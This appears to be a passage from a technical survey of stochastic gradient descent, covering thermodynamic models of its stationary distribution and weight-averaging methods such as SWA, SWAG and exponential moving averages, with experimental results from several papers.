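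They hypothesised that SGD minimises U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights, and T is a temperature that rises with η. To estimate the entropy, they took windows of 1,000 weight vectors from a run, linked each vector to its 50 nearest neighbours, and added up the lengths of the links. In D dimensions, doubling the distances raises the estimate by D ln 2. They defined T as dU/dS, the change in loss per unit of entropy between neighbouring learning rates, rather than calculating it from the noise. They then checked whether each measured run had the lowest U − TS of any run at its own temperature, and whether T rose with η.

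A convolutional network with 8 channels, which could not fit all the training images, passed the test at 18 of the 28 learning rates, from 0.00018 to 0.01. Below this range the runs had not settled, and above it the weights behaved much like a random walk on the sphere. A network with 64 channels, which could fit the images, passed between 0.001 and 0.0052. At smaller rates its loss and entropy kept falling, and the estimated temperature fell towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients of individual examples. These vanish when the network fits the data exactly, so SGD can converge to a point.

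The experiments did not confirm that the wide network would converge. As training went on, the gradients of single examples shrank more slowly than the full gradient, roughly as its 0.78th power, whereas near an exact fit the two should shrink in proportion. The exponent was closer to 1 with smaller training sets. It would take an impractical number of steps to find out whether the run on the full dataset would end at a point or settle into a distribution.

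The free-energy test is also easy to pass. In any quadratic basin with small η and constant noise, the excess loss is proportional to η and the entropy is (D/2) ln η plus a constant, so the temperature dU/dS is 2/D times the excess loss. This temperature always rises with η, and each learning rate minimises the free energy at its own temperature, whatever the shape of the noise. Passing the test therefore does not show whether the stationary distribution minimises a free energy built on the loss L or on a different potential Φ.

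In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) let the length r of the weights vary, add weight decay, and draw an analogy with an ideal gas. The gas obeys pV = RT, with pressure p, volume V, temperature T and constant R. In the analogy, p is λ, V is r²/2, R is (d − 1)/2 for d weights, and T is half the effective learning rate times the noise variance per direction. Substituting these into the gas law gives r⁴ = ηG/(2λ), the balance between growth and weight decay, so this part of the analogy restates a known result.

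Their main experiment used a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and λ. They chose a small network so that it could not fit the data exactly. The length of the weights followed the predicted fourth-root law except when η and λ were large. They estimated the entropy from the distances between nearest neighbours among 1,000 weight vectors, saved every 25 steps. Thermodynamics predicts how it should change with the settings:

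∂S/∂ ln η − ∂S/∂ ln λ = (d − 1)/2.

After they smoothed the estimates with a quadratic fit, the two sides agreed to within about 3%.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the thermodynamic model than it appears, because the relation follows from scale invariance alone. If we multiply η by c, divide λ by c, and multiply the initial weights by √c, the gradient shrinks by a factor of √c, so every iterate is exactly √c times the corresponding iterate of the original run. The entropy on the sphere therefore rises by (d − 1) ln √c, which is the relation above. It holds for any scale-invariant loss and any batch noise, as long as the run has a stationary distribution. This may be why it held even though the measured noise varied with ηλ, which the ideal-gas model does not allow.

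The entropy estimates are rough because the estimator's bias shrinks only like N^{−2/d} for N samples in d dimensions. With 43,692 weights, halving the bias would take 2^21,846 times as many samples. Sadrtdinov and colleagues assume instead that the bias is about the same at all settings and cancels in comparisons. Their 1,000 weight vectors also cover only 25,000 steps, or 64 epochs. A network whose weights drifted slowly over thousands of epochs, with the same spread in every 64-epoch window, would give the same entropy estimates as a stationary one.

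## Weight averaging, noise and test accuracy

Few training runs last long enough for all the weights to become stationary, but weight averaging doesn't require this. If the iterates fluctuate around a slowly moving centre in one basin, averaging them should remove the extra loss of about ½ tr(ΣH) that the fluctuations cause, without any change to the training run. Lowering the learning rate η should have a similar effect, because Σ shrinks with η.

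Lowering the learning rate can give up more progress toward the minimiser than averaging the iterates. Suppose a quadratic loss has a steep direction with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.001, and η = 0.1. Cutting the rate to 0.01 reduces the variance in the steep direction to about a tenth within 300 steps. In the flat direction, the variance is still 84% of its old value after 10,000 steps, and the mean has covered only 10% of its remaining distance to the minimiser, compared with 63% at the original rate. Averaging the iterates at the original rate can remove the noise in the steep direction and keep most of that progress, but the average also includes old iterates that are farther from the minimiser.

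### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) for neural networks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train in the usual way, typically for about 75% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Continue with a constant learning rate, or with one that falls for a few epochs, jumps back up and falls again.
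3. At the end of each epoch, or at the lowest point of each cycle, add the current weights to a running average in which every copy counts equally.
4. Run the averaged network on the training data once, to recompute the means and variances that its batch normalization layers need.

The table gives test accuracies, averaged over three runs. The baseline is SGD with a decaying learning rate, trained until more epochs no longer helped.

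| Network and dataset | Baseline | SWA, same epochs | SWA, 50% more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 93.59% | 93.64% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 95.28% | 95.56% | 95.83% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.18% | 96.45% | 96.79% |

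On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA on three pretrained networks raised their accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The baselines did not get the ten extra epochs, so some of this gain may come from longer training.

In an experiment closer to the stationary theory, Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from scratch for 300 epochs at a constant rate of 0.05. The individual networks stayed at a test accuracy of about 65%, but the average of the weights from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%. The theory predicts this large gap between the iterates and their mean, but only qualitatively, because ½ tr(ΣH) is a difference in training loss and the experiment compares test accuracies.

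Averaging the weights also approximates averaging the predictions. If a network's output f is smooth and the iterates are close together, the average of f over the iterates differs from f at their mean only by terms of second order in the distances. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on networks from a single run with a cyclical learning rate. Consecutive networks gave the same label to at most 87% of the test images, while the averaged network agreed with the ensemble of all the networks on 95%. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-164, SWA was nearly as accurate as such an ensemble (79.77% against 79.84%) and required running only one network at test time.

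### A Gaussian around the average

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, extended SWA to estimate the spread of the iterates as well as their mean. Their method, SWAG, treats a Gaussian fitted to the iterates as an approximate posterior. It has the SWA weights as its mean and the covariance

½(Σ_diag + Σ_low).

Σ_diag contains only the variance of each weight. Σ_low is the sample covariance of the weights at the ends of the last K epochs, so it also captures correlations, but only in K directions. Each part contains the full variances, so their sum is multiplied by ½, which also halves the correlations. To make a prediction, SWAG draws 30 networks from the Gaussian and averages their predicted probabilities.

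Maddox and colleagues judged the predictions by their negative log-likelihood on test data, which penalises confident mistakes. For a PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, SWAG scored 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG was about as accurate as SWA, so the improvement came mostly from its confidence matching its accuracy more closely.

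These results do not show that SGD samples from the posterior. Maddox and colleagues tested the assumptions of Mandt and colleagues on deep networks and found that these assumptions fail, because the loss is not convex and there are more parameters than examples. The learning rate also sets the width of SWAG's Gaussian, and the method does not tune the learning rate to match the posterior. Maddox and colleagues did find that the loss was close to quadratic in the main directions in which the iterates varied, and that the iterates varied more where the basin was wider. But they expect SWAG to underestimate the posterior's variance in a random direction, since the iterates explore only a small part of the space.

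The link between variance and width is surprising, because the noise measurements of Zhang, Yang and Tu imply that stationary iterates should spread at least as much in steep directions as in flat ones. The discrepancy may arise because the SWAG covariance includes movement along flat directions, where the weights are not yet stationary.

### Exponential moving averages

SWA requires a decision about when to start averaging. An exponential moving average (EMA) has no starting epoch and updates at every step:

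a_k = βa_{k−1} + (1 − β)θ_k,

where β is slightly below 1. The iterate from j steps ago has weight (1 − β)β^j, so the average age of the weights in the EMA is β/(1 − β) steps. Neu and Rosasco's geometric average instead gives the largest weight to the first iterates, which is why it behaves like ridge regression and an EMA does not.

Hu and colleagues calculate how much of the stationary variance an EMA leaves on a quadratic loss with curvature h. The fraction is

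(1 − β)(1 + βb) / ((1 + β)(1 − βb)), with b = 1 − ηh,

or roughly (1 − β)/(1 − β + ηh) when 1 − β and ηh are small. An EMA therefore removes noise only in directions where the iterate forgets its position faster than the EMA does.

A longer average also lags further behind while the weights are still moving. If the mean's distance from the minimiser is multiplied by b at each step, and b is larger than β, the EMA ends up (1 − β)/(1 − β/b) times as far away as the current mean. The table shows both effects at η = 0.1.

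| β | Average age in steps | Variance left, h = 1 | Variance left, h = 0.001 | Distance relative to the current mean, h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 8.7% | 99% | 1.01 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.9% | 91% | 1.11 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.1% | 50% | 2 after 10,000 steps, and growing |

Other ways of averaging face the same compromise. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes each average by its lag, which is the mean age of the copies, and by the share of the noise variance that remains, assuming the noise in different copies is independent. An equal average of ten copies has a lag of 4.5 copies and leaves 10% of the variance. If the averaging weights instead rise linearly from the oldest copy to the newest, the lag is 3 copies and 12.7% of the variance remains. No other average of the ten copies with that lag leaves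 less noise.

Block and Zhang (2025) propose an EMA with a correction for lag in *EMA Without the Lag*. They report that in fine-tuning, where batches are often small and the noise is large, it trains language models faster and to a better final result than an ordinary EMA or no averaging.

The EMA's lag disappears once the centre stops moving, but the stationary mean remains displaced from the minimiser. Hu and colleagues prove this displacement for the loss θ²/2 + a(sin θ − θ), with a between 0 and 1, whose minimiser is 0. The stationary mean is a(1 − E[cos θ]), which is positive. For a = 0.5, η = 0.1 and noise of variance 1, it is about 0.013. The EMA has the same mean for every β, so a longer window does not move its mean to the minimiser.

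### Averaging compared with learning-rate decay

If weight averaging and learning rate decay both remove noise, a run with a constant learning rate and averaged weights should match a run with a decaying learning rate. The evidence for this in large models depends on the length of the averaging window.

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, added weight averaging to seven tuned training recipes for tasks including image classification, translation and speech recognition. The averaged weights reached a target validation score in 78% of the usual steps on average, which cut the estimated computation for the whole suite by about 15%. The best averaging window covered about 1% of the training run. Averaging saved time because the averaged weights performed like those from a run with a shorter learning-rate decay schedule. The advantage shrank towards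 the end of training, when the learning rate was already low, and averaging could not fully replace the decay.

Averaging works better for language models if the window grows during training. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 and 300 million parameters at a constant learning rate and kept an EMA whose half-life was always 4% of the steps taken so far. They compared this single run at several lengths with separate cosine-decay runs, each tuned for its own length. With settings chosen at four times the amount of data that a common rule recommends, the averaged 150-million model had a validation loss at most 0.0051 higher than the cosine runs, up to 32 times the recommended amount. The 300-million model beat the cosine runs at every length from 4 to 16 times that amount. A growing window fits the theory, because flatter directions become relevant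 as the run gets longer, and noise in those directions takes longer to average out.

Averaging can improve more on the last iterate when the learning rate never decays. In *SwaFlow* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter language model that generates text by transforming noise, averaging lowered the held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968. The comparison has no run with decay, so it measures the noise in the last iterate, not the advantage of averaging over decay.

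Hu and colleagues found that, for diffusion models, learning-rate decay and weight averaging work best together. They trained a 675-million-parameter image generator on ImageNet and measured FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, for which lower is better. With a constant learning rate, removing the exponential moving average of the weights worsened FID by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

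| Training | FID |
|---|---|
| Decay in the last 40,000 steps, no EMA | 9.49 |
| Constant rate with EMA | 9.21 |
| Decay in the last 40,000 steps, with EMA | 9.12 |
| Schedule-Free | 9.05 |

The Schedule-Free optimizer keeps the learning rate constant, computes each gradient at a point between the current iterate and the average of all iterates so far, and returns that average. Adding decay to the EMA helped from four of five starting points and hurt from the fifth, so the timing matters.

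Hu and colleagues connect the advantage of Schedule-Free to the displaced mean, but the experiment does not isolate this cause. Schedule-Free may simply have made more progress because it used a learning rate four times as large, at which ordinary AdamW became unstable. After the decay, the averaged weights varied least between checkpoints, but their loss also stopped improving.

Averaging requires storing one more copy of the weights. *Through the River* (2025) describes this as a bottleneck for large language models. Engineers can avoid it by saving checkpoints and averaging them after training.

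### When averaging fails

Averaging weights from separate basins can fail, as in the example with two minima, but SWA usually avoids this problem because it starts from a trained network. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the loss along the line between the SWA weights and those of ordinary SGD and found that both were in the same basin.

Averaging iterates that have drifted a long way along a curved valley of minima can raise the loss, even when no barrier separates them. In the model with two weights and the loss ½(uv − 1)², the points (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) both fit the label exactly, but their average, (2.5, 0.625), has an output of 1.56 and a loss of 0.16. Short stretches of the valley are nearly straight, so averaging within them causes little error.

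Weight averaging most often fails when the weights are still drifting. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with 286 million parameters for 3,000 steps and averaged the last eight checkpoints, which were 32 steps apart. The equal average was worse than the final weights by 0.0007 bits per byte of validation text. Moving only 40% of the way from the final weights to the average improved on the final weights by 0.0008. These effects are small, but all five runs with different data orders gave the same pattern on average.

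They explain it with a quadratic model of the loss. Moving a fraction α towards the average changes the expected loss by a term proportional to α and another proportional to α². The first term is negative if the noise removed outweighs the lag, so a small move helps, but the second is always positive, so a full move can still hurt. *Extra-Merge* (2026), in contrast, cites earlier work in which equal averages of language-model checkpoints did better than an EMA. The two findings are compatible if, relative to their noise, the weights moved less between the averaged checkpoints in the earlier work.

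### Two explanations for a better mean

The mean can be better than a single iterate because averaging removes the noise, and also because the noise has shifted the mean to weights that predict better on new data, as a regularizer would. If noise removal is the whole explanation, a run with a well-chosen learning-rate decay should do just as well.

SWA offers some evidence for a regularizing effect. For the ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the SWA weights had a slightly higher training loss than ordinary SGD but a test error about 1.5 points lower, so the improvement cannot have come from a lower training loss. Izmailov and colleagues also found that the loss was asymmetric along the line between the two solutions, with SGD near a steep rise and SWA on the flatter side. The theory of the stationary mean also predicts a shift towards the flatter side.

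That agreement in direction does not establish why SWA improves test accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues emphasise that the training and test losses have slightly different minima, so a point in the middle of a wide region is a safer choice than one at its edge. The averaged weights may be in the middle because the iterates happened to surround it, whether or not their distribution was stationary. SWA may also gain accuracy as an ensemble does, because it approximates the average prediction of networks that make different mistakes.

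The gain seems to depend on a high learning rate late in training. When Izmailov and colleagues applied an EMA to a run with a decaying rate, it did about as well as ordinary SGD, and Ajroldi and colleagues likewise found only small improvements in the best validation score. A high rate increases the noise, and with it the shift of the mean, but it also lets the weights travel further. So comparing averaged runs at different rates cannot separate the two explanations.

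### Training without batch noise

A more direct test is to remove the noise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of the whole training set at every step, then changed the recipe until its accuracy matched SGD's. Each accuracy in the table is an average over five runs.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
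|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, more steps and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty over blocks of 128 images and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty over blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

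Geiping and colleagues used the penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for the mean path of SGD over an epoch, but with blocks of data instead of batches. They approximated the penalty's gradient by comparing loss gradients at two nearby points. They kept the blocks fixed throughout training, so neither the penalty nor batch normalization introduced randomness.

The images still had random flips and crops, which are another source of noise. Without any augmentation, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its original settings and 90.07% for SGD after retuning. Another experiment used ten augmented copies of the dataset made in advance, which keeps the extra data but removes the randomness. The full-batch recipe then reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. With random augmentation, the same recipe also matched or exceeded SGD for a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121,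 and came within 0.5 points of it for a VGG-16.

These results show that good accuracy on CIFAR-10 requires neither batch noise nor a displaced stationary mean, since a run without gradient noise has no noise-driven spread to displace the mean. Li, Malladi and Arora had found that adding Gaussian noise to full gradients restores the accuracy of SGD. Noise can therefore produce the benefit, but so can other changes to the training.

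It is less clear how much of SGD's own accuracy comes from the regularizing effect of its noise. More steps and clipping closed about 18 points of the 20-point accuracy gap between full-batch training and SGD, and these changes mainly help the optimizer make stable progress. The penalty and the higher learning rate it allowed closed the last 2. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty did not help.

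Those 2 points could support implicit regularization, because the penalty that replaced the noise describes the noise's average effect. But the full-batch steps were far too large for the derivation of the penalty to apply, and a penalty can improve accuracy without being the reason that SGD works. Adding the penalty to SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. One would expect such a small gain if SGD already had the penalty implicitly, but also if the network were close to the best accuracy it could reach.

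Another of their experiments separates the effect of randomness from that of small batches. When SGD used the same batches in the same order in every epoch, its accuracy was 95.25%, slightly below the 95.70% with reshuffling. With group normalization, which does not depend on the batch, the two accuracies were 94.44% and 94.55%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit of small batches therefore does not need a random order. It may come from the differences between batches, which the penalty measures, or from taking many more steps.

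Full-batch training is not a practical alternative to SGD because it used ten times as many passes through the data, and the penalty roughly doubled the computation in each pass.

### Noise in language-model training

Language models often see each piece of text only once during pretraining, so noise has no overfitting to prevent. θ\* is then the best point in its basin for new text too, and a stationary mean displaced from θ\* cannot be better. Noise can still help by leading the weights to a different basin or a better part of the same valley.

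Meterez and colleagues trained this way, without repeating any data, and tested how the need for learning-rate decay depends on the noise. They raised the batch size of the 150-million-parameter model from 256 to 4,096, which makes the noise variance 16 times smaller. If decay mainly serves to remove noise, it should matter less at the larger batch size. Consistent with this, a constant rate with averaging did better than cosine decay at every training length except the shortest. The schedules were compared at a single batch size, so the result does not show whether a noisier run would have found better weights.

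Ousherovitch and Wang's experiments also used each batch once. When they raised the final learning rate from 5% to 15% of its peak, the final weights were worse by 0.0038 bits per byte, but the partially averaged weights were better by 0.0008. A higher final rate again favoured the averaged weights when they replaced the original mixture of optimizers with AdamW alone.

A one-step calculation explains this without any regularization. Suppose SGD takes a step of size η from θ_0 to θ_1, and we return (1 − α/2)θ_1 + (α/2)θ_0. A step of size (1 − α/2)η would have reached the same point. The best learning rate for the returned point is therefore 1/(1 − α/2) times the best rate for θ_1, or twice as large if we return the midpoint. Over many steps, a higher rate also allows more progress in flat directions, while averaging removes the extra noise in steep ones.

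Validation losses alone cannot rule out the regularizing explanation, since a higher rate might also have moved the weights to a flatter region where they predict better. To test this, one could lower the noise, for example with larger batches, while keeping the learning rate and the number of steps the same. If the averaged weights then do at least as well, the noise only hurt in that run. If they do worse, the noise was helping in some way that averaging does not explain.
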